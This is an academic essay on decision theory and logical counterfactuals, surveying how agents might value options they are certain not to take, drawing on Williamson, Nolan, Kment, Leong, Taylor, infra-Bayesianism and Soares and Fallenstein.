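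Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a similar problem without a coin. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always chose the best option and knew everything that follows from its beliefs would contradict itself. If it knew that it would take the sure 0.5, it would know that the other option was worth 1 and take that instead. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the sure 0.5. One hypothesis recommends this option and predicts a reward of 0.5, which is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimates are always at least 0.5. Because it must not overestimate, its rewards must also average at least 0.5. The second option always pays 0 when the agent takes it, so the agent must take the first almost every time.

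Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its account balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. In the two-box problem, a hypothesis that promises a prize in the left box therefore loses its bid whenever it wins the auction. Every account also receives a small allowance, so no hypothesis is permanently unable to compete. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, but the total allowance paid out per round shrinks towards 0, and so does the average overestimation.

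The agent needs slightly more computing time than any hypothesis it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute what the agent was about to do, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent could never test this hypothesis, because it would never do what the hypothesis recommended. The trick is the same as in the diagonal rule, except that here the hypothesis does the opposite of what the agent will do.

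Like logical induction, the theory gives no guarantee about any single choice. It also accounts only for the reward in the current round, and it often doesn't determine what the agent will learn to do. For example, when two such agents repeatedly play a game against each other, they can end up close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these patterns include cooperation.

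In Newcomb's problem, these agents learn to take only the opaque box, because a hypothesis that recommends this and predicts a $1 million payoff proves accurate. A causal decision theorist will object that in every round, the agent would have been $1,000 richer if it had taken both boxes. Oesterheld and colleagues do not have to answer this objection within their theory, since the theory does not define what an untaken option would have paid.

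## Treating all inconsistent theories alike

The agents that Oesterheld and colleagues describe never have to value an option they do not take. But most decision rules need a value for every option, so anyone who uses one must decide how to value an option when the agent's theory of it is inconsistent. The simplest answer is to give all such options the same value.

Suppose an agent knows that it will take the $10 note, but could also take the $5 note or set fire to both. Its theories of taking the $5 and of starting the fire are both inconsistent, so by explosion each contains every statement. Since a theory is a set of statements, the two theories are identical. A rule that depends only on what a theory contains must therefore value the two options equally. Anyone who prefers the $5 to the fire must be relying on something else, such as the order in which the agent would prove things or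 which of its beliefs it ought to give up first.

### Counterpossibles

Many philosophers take a similar view of conditionals. A *counterpossible* is a counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible, such as "if 6 were prime, 35 would be composite". Lewis thought that a counterfactual ought to be true whenever its "if" part logically implies its "then" part. Since a contradiction logically implies everything, every counterfactual that begins with one would then be true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends the more general view that all counterpossibles are true, including those whose "if" part is impossible for reasons other than logic, such as whales being fish.

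One of his arguments starts from the possible-worlds account of counterfactuals. If A is impossible, there are no worlds where A holds, so for any B there are no worlds where both A and B hold. All counterpossibles must therefore have the same truth value. "If A were so, A would be so" is surely true, so they are all true. He also gives a shorter argument. An impossible A cannot hold at all, so it cannot hold without B. And if A cannot hold without B, then B would hold if A did.

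His best evidence comes from mathematics. Let p! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because dividing it by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1, and there would be no larger primes to divide it by. But it would also not be prime, because it is larger than p. So if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and not prime. Therefore, there is no largest prime. Mathematicians accept these conditionals, although each begins with an impossibility and the last ends with a contradiction.

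Yet many counterpossibles seem false. Daniel Nolan's best-known example is about squaring the circle, the impossible task of constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass. It seems obvious that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly done this, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, since they would never have heard of it. On Williamson's view, it is also true that they would have cared.

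Williamson attributes our reluctance to how we normally judge conditionals. We suppose the "if" part, ask whether we would then accept the "then" part, and take the same attitude to the whole conditional. This usually works, but it fails in the proof about primes. Even while supposing that p is the largest prime, we reject the idea that a number could be both prime and not prime, yet we accept the conditional. Williamson's *Counterpossibles* compares such cases to "every golden mountain is a valley". This sounds false, but logicians now count it as true because there are no golden mountains.

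In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto, French and colleagues (2017) reply that the facts we hold fixed depend on the context. In a proof about primes, we hold the rest of arithmetic fixed, so the contradiction follows. In a discussion of whether there are only finitely many numbers, we might correctly say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime.

They apply this to another of Nolan's examples. Somebody asks me what 5 + 7 is, and I answer 11. The claim "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got the sum right" seems false, but Williamson argues that it is true. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1. So if I gave 0 right answers, I gave 1. Berto and colleagues point out that this argument holds fixed the usual facts about subtracting 1, which is odd if we are supposing that addition works differently. We need only hold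 fixed that I answered 11 and that 11 is not 13 to conclude that I got the sum wrong.

They also doubt that a rule of thumb can explain all our judgments. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" seems false, and so does "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday". Supposing a contradiction about the weather gives us no opinion about the day, so Williamson can explain why we don't accept either sentence, but it is harder for him to explain why we reject both.

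On Berto and colleagues' own view, a counterfactual can change from true to false when we replace one name with another name for the same thing. Williamson objects to this, but they accept it. They say that if the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, modern astronomy would be badly mistaken. But if the Morning Star were not the Morning Star, the mistake would be in logic, not astronomy, even though both names refer to Venus.

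The dispute extends to science. According to *Against Vacuism*, scientific reasoning seems to need counterpossibles that are not trivially true. In computability theory, for example, Church proved that no program can decide which statements of basic logic are valid. If one could, another program could decide which programs eventually stop, because the second problem reduces to the first. But it does not seem to follow that a program could decide which statements of arithmetic are true. *The counterpossibles of science* answers that such conditionals can be useful even if all of them are true. We learn from them by reasoning from the "if" part to the "then" part while ignoring that the "if" part is impossible.

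I think neither side can settle what an agent should do. Williamson's view is about suppositions that could not have been true, not those that merely contradict what we know. He counts "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" as false, even though we know that thinking has occurred. A person who is certain that she will take the $10 could still have taken the $5, so his view does not imply that she would have become a millionaire if she had. His view applies more directly to a program with known code, because what that code returns is a mathematical fact.

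Williamson denies that a counterpossible can be used in reasoning just because it is true. On his view, it is true that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing this. Similarly, a program could accept that it would get a million dollars if it returned 5 without treating this as a reason to return 5, but it would still need to assign a value to returning 5.

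### Choosing one value for every inconsistent option

Suppose the agent with the two notes is certain which note it will take. It values that note at its face value. Its theory of taking the other note is inconsistent, so it gives that note a fixed value. It then takes whichever note it values more. The table lists the results for several ways of choosing the fixed value.

| Value of the note it has ruled out | Agent certain that it takes the $5 | Agent certain that it takes the $10 |
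|---|---|---|
| Worst possible | Takes the $5 | Takes the $10 |
| Best possible | Takes the $10 | Takes the $5 |
| Undefined | Takes the $5 | Takes the $10 |
| Whatever it proves first | Depends on the search | Depends on the search |
| $7 | Takes the $10 | Takes the $10 |

An agent that assigns the worst possible value to inconsistent theories always does what it expects to do. Its choice therefore depends entirely on what it happens to believe about itself, so anyone who convinces it that it will take the $5 can make it do so. The rule may still seem cautious, since the agent can't tell what else would go wrong if it did something it knows it won't do.

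If inconsistent theories get the best possible value, the agent always does something other than what it expects, so it can never be both certain and right about its choice. This has much the same effect as the diagonal rule, which protects the agent as long as it never becomes certain. But an agent that is never certain has no inconsistent theory to which it could apply the value. If a reliable friend convinces the agent that it will take the $10, it takes the $5. The value also guides the agent poorly when there are more than two options. An agent choosing among notes of $1, $5 and $10, and certain that it will take the $5, values the $1 and the $10 equally.

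If an agent conditions on an option to which it gives a credence of 0, the option's value is undefined. The agent then has nothing to compare with the note it expects to take, so it takes that note. Some philosophers, including Hájek, would avoid the problem by treating conditional credences as basic instead of defining them by a ratio. The agent could then be certain that it will take the $10, and also certain that it ends up with $5 given that it takes the $5. But this lets the agent value the $5 above the fire, so it no longer treats all inconsistent theories alike. Williamson adds that the approach fails for a supposition that holds in none of the cases under consideration. Such a supposition entails both X and not-X, so each would have a conditional credence of 1, although the two should add up to 1.

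If an agent values an inconsistent option at whichever payoff it proves first, it may in effect give the option the worst possible value or the best. Benson-Tilsen's agent in effect gives the worst value when the option's list of payoffs begins with 0, and the best when the list begins with the highest payoff. Because different options can have different lists, the agent may also value two inconsistent options differently for reasons unrelated to the options themselves.

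A middling value such as $7 gives good results only if it lies between the worth of the best option and the worth of the second best. With a value of $7, the agent takes the $10 whatever it expects, so it can be right about its choice only if it expects to take the $10. But the same agent would refute every prediction about a choice between $1 and $2, and fulfil every prediction about a choice between $20 and $50. To know where to put the value, an agent would already have to know what its options were worth.

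### Material conditionals and nothing else

Perhaps the agent can avoid needing such a value by choosing before it knows what it will do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher in agent foundations, has described a view called *counterfactual nonrealism*, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. While the agent is choosing, it doesn't know which action it will take, so it can use material conditionals to work out what each action would guarantee. It then takes the action with the highest guaranteed expected utility. Afterwards, every material conditional about the actions it didn't take is true, but the agent no longer needs them.

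This is a fair description of how Slepnev's program usually succeeds. But an agent that becomes certain of its choice too early again acts on whatever it proves first, and may take the $5 because of a spurious proof. Taylor recognizes this and thinks nonrealists probably need the diagonal rule.

The view also makes it hard to criticize anyone else's choice. Suppose we read the code of a program that takes the $5 because of a spurious proof. We want to say that it would have done better to take the $10. But we know that it takes the $5, so for us it is equally true that it gets $10 if it takes the $10, and that it gets nothing. If these material conditionals are all there is, we cannot say what its mistake cost it. Taylor grants that the view leads to a kind of relativism, in which agents that know different things judge the same action differently. This seems a high price, since the whole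 problem began with the observation that the program takes the wrong note. (Taylor has since come to prefer a view on which an agent that acted differently would have had different code.)

### Boxes one can see into

Treating all inconsistent theories alike is least plausible when the agent can see what it would get. Suppose the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and the predictor never errs. If you see the million, your theory of what would happen if you took both boxes is inconsistent, and so is your theory of what would happen if you burned them. But surely you would get $1,001,000 if you took both and only ashes if you burned them.

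One reply is that nobody ever collects the $1,001,000, because anyone who would take both boxes on seeing the million finds that box empty. Some researchers in agent foundations sum this up with the motto "decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent." On this view, you should take only the one box because the people who do so are the ones who see the million. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, as they do when the box is opaque.

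A defender of the motto illustrates it with a predictor that cooks you dinner and serves only meals it predicts you will eat. If it serves you something you hate, you can infer that you will eat it, so your theory of refusing is inconsistent. The defender thinks you should still refuse, because the predictor never serves that meal to someone who would refuse it.

The motto does not treat all inconsistent theories alike. At dinner it recommends refusing the meal, the option whose theory is inconsistent, but in front of the million it recommends taking one box, the option whose theory is consistent. If we gave every inconsistent option the best possible value, you would refuse the meal but also take both boxes. If we gave it the worst possible value, you would take one box but eat the meal. The defender gets both cases right, by his own standards, because he compares what happens to people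 who are disposed to act in different ways. Someone disposed to take both boxes finds $1,000, and someone disposed to burn them finds $1,000 and destroys it, so these acts have definite and different consequences. The defender and the causal decision theorist therefore agree that such acts have consequences, and disagree, as in the original problem, about what to hold fixed.

A critic of the motto objected that you cannot literally make your situation inconsistent, because you are in it. He also saw no way to decide which of the actions you won't take count as available. The defender answered that a program comes with a list of possible outputs. The difficulty is working out the consequences of the outputs it knows it won't return.

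The critic proposed considering what the program would return if it received an *input* representing the situation. A program can have a response to "here is a meal you hate" even if nobody gives it that input, so no contradiction arises. This seems the clearest way to understand the motto. As the defender pointed out, it helps less when the agent predicts its choice by its own reasoning, because that reasoning is not an input from outside.

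### An infinite reward for contradicting the prediction

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot describe their whole environment, offers a formal way to compare dispositions. Each of its hypotheses is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet. Under a given hypothesis, the agent judges each policy by the worst expected result that any distribution in the set gives. Researchers imagine an opponent, Murphy, who picks the worst distribution for the agent.

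*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* represents a predictor in this theory with a separate environment for each policy the predictor might expect. If the agent departs from the expected policy, it enters "Nirvana", which counts as an infinite reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids any environment in which the agent would contradict the prediction.

In the case of the two notes, Murphy can choose an environment based on the prediction that the agent will take the $5 or one based on the prediction that it will take the $10. If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5 in the first environment and an infinite reward in the second, so its worst result is $5. If it takes the $10, its worst result is $10, so it takes the $10. In the original Newcomb's problem, the worst result of taking one box is $1 million and the worst result of taking both is $1,000, so the agent takes one.

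This device gives every contradiction the best possible value, which led to disaster when the agent was certain of its choice. It works here because the agent evaluates each option with the prediction that fits it, instead of holding one prediction fixed while comparing options. Mismatched combinations do not affect the result, and *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* shows that one can remove them and work without Nirvana. Making them infinitely bad would fail, because every option would then have an infinitely bad worst case and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

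The reward also has to be large enough. If contradicting the prediction paid only $500 in Newcomb's problem, the worst result of either choice would be $500. An infinite reward is large enough even if the agent has only a small chance of contradicting the prediction.

It does not help if the agent has no chance at all, as can happen with transparent boxes. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* considers a version with $1 in one box and either $100 or nothing in the other. The predictor puts in the $100 if and only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. A policy now has to cover what the agent does both when that box is full and when it is empty. The table shows what each policy earns in the environments Murphy can choose from. In the table, "one" means taking only the box that may contain $100.

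| Agent's policy | Predictor expects "one" if full | Predictor expects "both" if full, "one" if empty | Predictor expects "both" in either case | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if full, one if empty | $100 | $0 | infinite | $0 |
| One if full, both if empty | $100 | infinite | $1 | $1 |
| Both if full, one if empty | infinite | $0 | infinite | $0 |
| Both in either case | infinite | infinite | $1 | $1 |

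An agent with the policy in the second row would get $100 from a real predictor. But Murphy can choose the environment where the prediction is that the agent takes both boxes in either case. The box is then empty, and the agent takes both, as predicted. The prediction is wrong only about what the agent would have done with a full box. The agent never sees a full box, so it never reaches Nirvana, and its policy ties with always taking both boxes.

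If the predictor had a known minimum chance of filling the box by mistake, the agent would have a chance to prove it wrong, and the tie would disappear. For a perfect predictor, the post gives the full box an infinitesimal chance of appearing anyway. Murphy must then avoid the false prediction, because even an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana counts as infinitely good for the agent. The second policy's worst result rises to $100, while always taking both boxes still yields $1.

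## Making the theory consistent by giving up part of what the agent knows

An infra-Bayesian agent changes its belief about the prediction to fit each option. An agent can do the same with any belief that conflicts with an option. To evaluate the $5 note, it supposes that it takes the note, then drops enough background beliefs to make the result consistent. The new theory no longer implies every statement, so the agent can learn something from it, but it has to decide which beliefs to drop.

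### More than one way to restore consistency

Suppose that the agent with the two notes believes the following:

1. One note is worth $5, the other is worth $10, and I may take only one.
2. I am a program that always takes the larger sum.
3. I take the $10.

The agent then supposes that it takes the $5. Dropping belief 3 alone does not help, because beliefs 1 and 2 imply it. The agent could make an exception to belief 2 for this one choice, give up belief 2 altogether, or give up belief 1. To see how these options differ, suppose that the agent will choose between $1 and $100 tomorrow, whatever it does today.

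| What the agent gives up along with "I take the $10" | What it expects if it takes the $5 |
|---|---|
| Belief 2, for today's choice only | $5 today and $100 tomorrow |
| Belief 2 altogether | $5 today, and either $1 or $100 tomorrow |
| Belief 1 | More today than the other note would bring, and $100 tomorrow |

All three theories are consistent, so the agent cannot use consistency to choose among them. The first two at least lead to the same choice, since the agent expects $110 if it takes the $10.

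Dropping the wrong belief can also change the choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two options and would take the better one only if hit by cosmic rays. When it conditions on taking the better option, it gives up the belief that it is working properly. It concludes that the rays have damaged it and that it should pay a large sum to be reset. If the options are $5 and $10 and a reset costs $8, the agent values the $10 option at only $2, so it takes the $5. It has confused what could make it take the $10 with what would happen if it did.

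### Cutting the act off from its causes

Causal decision theorists drop the agent's beliefs about what causes its act. Soares and Fallenstein describe Judea Pearl's version of the procedure. One draws a graph in which each node stands for a feature of the situation and arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an option, one deletes the arrows leading into the node for the agent's act, sets that node to the option, and follows the arrows out of it to work out what else changes.

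In the example of the two notes, the graph has an arrow from the agent's program to its act. If we remove that arrow, "I take the $5" conflicts with nothing else in the graph. The program is unchanged, so it takes the $100 tomorrow, as in the first row of the table.

This answer is sensible, but it requires a strange explanation of how the act comes about. Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes such an agent as being one kind of person until the moment of decision and then "magically" acting like another. Lewis's account of counterfactuals has the same oddity. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* explains that, on this account, if our world is deterministic, the nearest worlds where you act differently are like ours until about the time of the act. Then a small violation of our laws of nature, a "miracle", makes you act differently, and after that the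 laws hold again. So you give up the belief that our laws hold without exception.

The procedure also needs a graph in which the act is a single node. An accurate description of a computer would mention only transistors or smaller parts, so somebody has to decide which of them make up the act. Soares and Fallenstein add that some acts may take more computation than others and overheat the machine. A graph without the transistors may leave out this effect.

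They think causal decision theory has a worse problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, with the same payoffs as before (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects). Neither program's act causes the other's. When one program considers changing its act, it therefore holds fixed the probability p that the other cooperates:

- Cooperating is worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p.
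- Defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Defecting looks better by 1 whatever p is, so both programs defect and each gets 1. But this calculation includes cases where one program cooperates and the other defects, which cannot happen. Each program has kept its opinion about the other's act and dropped its belief that the two acts are the same. Many decision theorists think this is right. Soares and Fallenstein think that if you ever met an opponent guaranteed to act as you do, you would do better to cooperate.

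### Cutting at the algorithm

Their graphical proposal is to make the cut further back, at what the agent's algorithm returns. The graph for the Prisoner's Dilemma then has one node for the algorithm, with arrows to both acts:

1. Set the algorithm's node to "cooperate". Both programs cooperate, and the agent gets 2.
2. Set it to "defect". Both programs defect, and the agent gets 1.
3. Return the better output, "cooperate".

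The agent has kept the belief that the two programs do the same thing and dropped whatever it believed about what they do.

Suppose that someone draws the graph with a separate node for each program's algorithm. Setting the first node to "cooperate" leaves the second program cooperating with probability p, so cooperating is again worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, and the agent defects. The method recommends cooperation only if whoever draws the graph already knows that the two programs perform the same computation. That is hard to find out, because one program may be written in a different language or its author may have disguised it. No algorithm can determine in every case whether two programs give the same output.

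Recognizing copies would not be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should still cooperate. To get this result, the graph needs an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's act and another from a source of chance. The graph is harder still to draw for an opponent that acts on a rough model of the agent and contains no copy of it. Drawing it would require knowing how changing one mathematical fact changes others, and Soares and Fallenstein say it is not at all clear how to define this. One attraction of the proof-based method they tried next is that a proof about the whole environment accounts for the copies automatically.

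### Forgetting the choice

Leong would rather erase some of what the agent knows than change the output of a fixed algorithm, since changing it is also impossible. Leong erases enough that more than one option fits what is left, and then compares consistent models of the different options.

For the two notes, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability q and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 5q, which is largest when q is 0, so it should take the $10. Leong sees no drawback to this forgetting, because the agent can compare the notes without knowing whether it prefers more money.

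The agent does need to know what kind of agent it is if other choices follow. In one of Leong's examples, you face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. If you take one box, you will then choose between $1,000 and $2,000. If you take both, you will choose between nothing and $10 million. If you have forgotten that you prefer more money, you can't tell whether taking both boxes brings $1,000 or $10,001,000 in total. Leong's solution is to evaluate whole policies, which cover the later choices too. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million, and you can find it without knowing what kind of agent you are.

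One may have to erase more than the agent's choice. In the original problem with transparent boxes, an agent who sees the million can infer its choice, so Leong erases what the agent sees as well as what it does. Two consistent models remain. In one, the agent sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1 million. In the other, the agent sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. Leong therefore recommends taking one box.

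But one could instead keep "I see the million" and erase "the predictor never errs". This also leaves two consistent models, and now taking one box brings $1 million while taking both brings $1,001,000. A causal decision theorist would choose this erasure. Leong's requirement that the models be consistent is met either way, so it doesn't settle the old dispute about Newcomb's problem. The two sides would now disagree about which belief to erase.

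A critic similarly complained that forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly simplifies the problem. Leong replied that deontology and virtue ethics also have many free parameters, and that one could not expect much more at such an early stage. Leong also thinks a rule for what to erase would be easier to justify than a method that reasons directly from contradictions, because the rule's models could at least be true. On this view, the diagonal rule is a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten its choice.

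The critic also worried that an agent inside a problem has to find the right facts to forget by itself, while a decision theorist outside the problem can erase them by hand. Leong deliberately starts with the outsider's question of whether the agent chose well, and regards the agent's own question as harder.

### An agent with different code

Jessica Taylor's preferred view is more definite about what to drop. Imagine a robot that has read its code, which she calls A, and has taken the $10. Later it runs A and finds that A always takes the $10 in that situation. It still wants to say that it could have taken the $5. But it is mathematically impossible for A to take the $5 there, so Taylor suggests that the robot should instead suppose that its code was not A. The same code cannot produce two different policies, so a robot with a different policy would have read different code.

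The robot keeps all of mathematics and gives up a belief about itself. Whether it can prove that A takes the $10 no longer matters, because the proof is about A, and when the robot considers taking the $5 it supposes that it is a different program. Taylor therefore thinks such an agent does not need the diagonal rule.

Taylor's view requires giving up the ordinary assumption that what you see now does not depend on what you do later. On this view, which code you read depends on your whole policy, including what you do after reading it. Supposing that you had a different policy also means supposing a different past, because your programmers would have had to write different code.

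Taylor admits that the view does not determine which other code the robot would have had. One suggestion is a program exactly like A, except that it takes the $5 in this one situation. That again gives the first row of the table. But the troll under the bridge might count an exception in the code as a dumb reason to cross.

Another possibility is the most plausible program that takes the $5, but a critic worries that this could lead the agent to choose badly. Suppose a robot has faced the same two options many times, and the first has always paid $10. Worlds where somebody builds a robot that chooses the second option despite that experience may be very unlike ours, and in them the second option might well pay $100. If the robot evaluates the second option by looking at those worlds, it may choose it and get only $5. The critic concedes that this argument is loose, since Taylor has not specified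 a decision procedure.

Taylor answers that if a program supposed to get as much money as possible takes the $5, it is easier to believe that the program does not maximize money than that the $5 was the larger sum. This seems right as an explanation of a choice the robot has already made. But a robot that is still choosing needs to know what taking the $5 would bring, and it can go wrong in the same way as the agent that thought cosmic rays had hit it.

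### Keeping the past and the laws

Kment thinks an agent should hold fixed every fact its decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws of nature. He rejects both the miracle and a general license to suppose that the past was different. His argument begins with a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. In it, you are certain that determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws together settle everything you do, and you must either raise your arm or not. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together make it inevitable that you do *not* raise it.

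| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Do not raise it | +$1 | −$10 |

If you raise your arm, P is false and you lose $1. If you don't, P is true and you win $1. So you should not raise it. But your decision affects neither the past nor the laws, so causal decision theory holds the probability of P fixed at some value c. Raising your arm is then worth 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1, and not raising it is worth c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10. Raising your arm looks better by $9 whatever c is.

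The calculation goes wrong because it includes a case in which P is true and you raise your arm anyway, which would require a miracle. Kment describes taking such cases into account as a form of wishful thinking, because you are certain that the laws hold.

He proposes evaluating each option *on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your decision does not affect*. To evaluate raising your arm, you assume that the past and the laws allow it. Since you believe in determinism, you conclude that they make it inevitable. P is then false, and you lose $1. By the same reasoning, you gain $1 if you don't raise your arm. You still accept the laws and treat the past as fixed, and you give up only your prior opinion about what the past was.

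Joyce defends the causal recommendation in a similar bet by dropping determinism instead. He says that if the past and the laws leave you only one option, you don't face a choice, so you should evaluate your options on the assumption that they leave you more than one. Kment replies with a bet on determinism itself. Suppose you are almost certain that determinism is true. Betting on it pays $1 million if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it costs you $1 million if it is true and pays $1 otherwise. If you assume that determinism is false, betting against it is better by a dollar, but it would be foolish to do so when you are almost certain that you would lose $1 million.

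Surprisingly, under Kment's rule, what you should do in Newcomb's problem depends on whether you think that the past and the laws determine your choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and you think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If you are certain that the past and the laws determine your choice, the opaque box alone is worth $990,000 and both boxes are worth $11,000, the same values you get by conditioning on your choice. If you are certain that they do not, the opaque box alone is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000. You should still take both if you think the past gave your choice a 99.99% chance, but you should take only the opaque box if you think the past gave your choice a 100% chance.

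Kment defends this sudden jump by pointing out that what you can infer about the box also changes suddenly. If the past settles your choice, then by assuming that an option is compatible with the past, you can infer what you will do, and hence what the predictor probably put in the box. You can infer nothing about the box from that assumption if the past leaves both options open. This explains where the jump comes from, but it may not satisfy anyone who found it odd that so small a difference should matter so much.

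For the agent with the two notes, the proposal works in one case and fails in another. If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, but thinks that the past and the laws leave both options open, it can still work out that taking the other note would bring $5. This improves on conditioning on an option with a credence of 0. But if the agent knows its program and knows that the program will run without error, it is certain that the unaffected facts rule out taking the $5. Kment then wants it to evaluate that option on an assumption to which it gives a credence of 0. To get an answer, the agent has to give up one of those facts, and his rule does not specify which.

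### Fact, convention or purpose

Kment and the causal decision theorists he criticizes both hold that what to drop depends on a matter of fact, namely what your decision causes. They also agree that the decision affects neither the past nor the laws, yet they disagree about Ahmed's bet. Knowing what causes what is therefore not enough. One must also decide what to do when an option conflicts with facts it does not affect.

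*Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, a reply to Leong, takes the middle position that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and which of them do well depends on what actually causes what. Selection for achieving certain results therefore favors agents that reason causally. This is a good reason to think causal beliefs are useful. But the organisms under selection really exist and really differ, so selection never involves supposing that one of them acts against its own nature. In that respect it is closer to Taylor's comparison of different programs than to a miracle.

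Leong came to think that convention plays a large part in counterfactuals. *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* (2019) compares two ways of stating Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor is usually called Omega. "Omega is a perfect predictor" suggests that Omega is right whatever you choose. "You find out from an infallible source that Omega will predict your choice correctly" may mean only that Omega is right about the choice you actually make. Similarly, "the first box always contains $1,000" seems to cover every option, while "the first box contains $1,000" may not. Leong uses this to argue against the erasure method. If the wording already settles which facts to keep, we may not need to erase anything, and if it doesn't, the problem is ambiguous.

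This explains some of the disagreement about puzzles, since two people may argue about a predictor without noticing that they understand "perfect" differently. It helps the agent with the two notes less, because that agent has no problem statement to interpret.

*Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* gives convention a different role. It holds that when we reason sensibly from a logically impossible supposition, words such as "not" and "or" change their meaning to fit another logic, so the supposition expresses something coherent. Without that change, every conditional that begins with the supposition is trivially true. This could make sense of a debate about rival logics. But changing the meaning of "not" would not tell an agent what the $5 note would bring.

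The remaining answer is to drop the beliefs whose removal makes the agent choose well. A participant in the discussion of Taylor's view applied this answer to machines. Whoever builds a machine has to decide which beliefs it edits before it reasons, and can treat this as a free design choice. Soares and Fallenstein also judge methods largely by how well agents do with them. For the agent itself, this answer may be circular, because the agent would have to know what would happen if it reasoned differently. A designer is better placed, since she can build both kinds of program and compare how they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she would find that two programs that cut at the act get 1 each, while two that cut at the algorithm get 2 each.

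But even for the designer, the best program depends on what she can change. Soares and Fallenstein agree that if she could reprogram one of the two after the copying, she should make it defect, because it would get 3 while the other still cooperated. If she has to write the program before the copying, she should make it cooperate.

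## Ranking inconsistent theories

Every method in the last section removes the contradiction before the agent compares its options. An agent could instead leave the contradictions in place and look for differences between its inconsistent theories. Its theories of taking the $5 note and of burning both notes imply exactly the same statements, but most people would say that burning them is worse.

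Ranking *theories* by how inconsistent they are is easily confused with ranking *options* by the outcomes their theories predict. Suppose a friend has told an agent that it will not take a $5 note, and a calculation of a thousand steps, which the agent has not done, would show that it will not take a $1 note either. The theory that the agent takes the $5 leads to a contradiction at once, while the theory that it takes the $1 does so only after a much longer calculation. The second theory therefore ranks higher, although the $5 note is worth more. A decision rule needs a ranking of options, and that ranking is supposed to come from the ranking of theories.

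### Closeness of impossible worlds

Philosophers who deny that all counterpossibles are trivially true often extend Lewis's account of counterfactuals. In 1997 Daniel Nolan proposed adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. For every impossibility, there is a world where it holds, and "if A were so, X would be so" is true if X holds in the nearest worlds where A does, whether or not those worlds are possible. Any rule of logic, including explosion, can fail in an impossible world. For example, in the nearest worlds where Hobbes secretly squared the circle, geometry is different, but sick children in South America still don't care about it.

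Francesco Berto and Mark Jago develop this account in their book *Impossible Worlds* (2019). In one of their examples, one impossible world is just like ours except that somebody's T-shirt is both white all over and black all over. In another, every statement is true. The world with the T-shirt seems much closer to ours, so even contradictory worlds can differ in how close they are to the actual world.

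Nolan also suggested that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. This condition preserves ordinary logic whenever the supposition is possible. For example, two logically equivalent suppositions hold in the same possible worlds, so they have the same consequences. But a possible world that contains only a single atom seems less like ours than an impossible world where Hobbes once did something impossible without anyone noticing.

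Nolan's condition can cause problems for the agent with the two notes. If the agent is a program that returns 10, it is mathematically impossible for the program to return 5, but the machine running it could still hand over the $5 note if a chip failed. Under Nolan's condition, every world where a chip fails is closer than any world where the intact program returns something else. The agent would therefore evaluate the $5 by asking what happens when its hardware breaks, much like the agent that thought cosmic rays had hit it.

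The agent could avoid this by supposing something about its program instead of its machine. But then all the relevant worlds are impossible, and the agent has to know which are nearest. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail if a program returns what it does not return, and how that failure affects other programs. They are unsure whether these questions are meaningful. In one impossible world, the program returns 5 and the agent ends up with $5. In another, the program still picks the larger sum, and 5 is larger than 10. The first seems closer, but calling it closer just means that the agent should keep its arithmetic and give up its belief about its program, without giving a reason why it should.

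### How long it takes to reach a contradiction

An inconsistent theory implies every statement, but some statements take longer to prove than others. "I end up with $5" follows quickly from "I take the $5", while "I end up with a million dollars" may be provable only through a contradiction. One could therefore rank theories by the length of their shortest proof of a contradiction, and trust the conclusions that have much shorter proofs.

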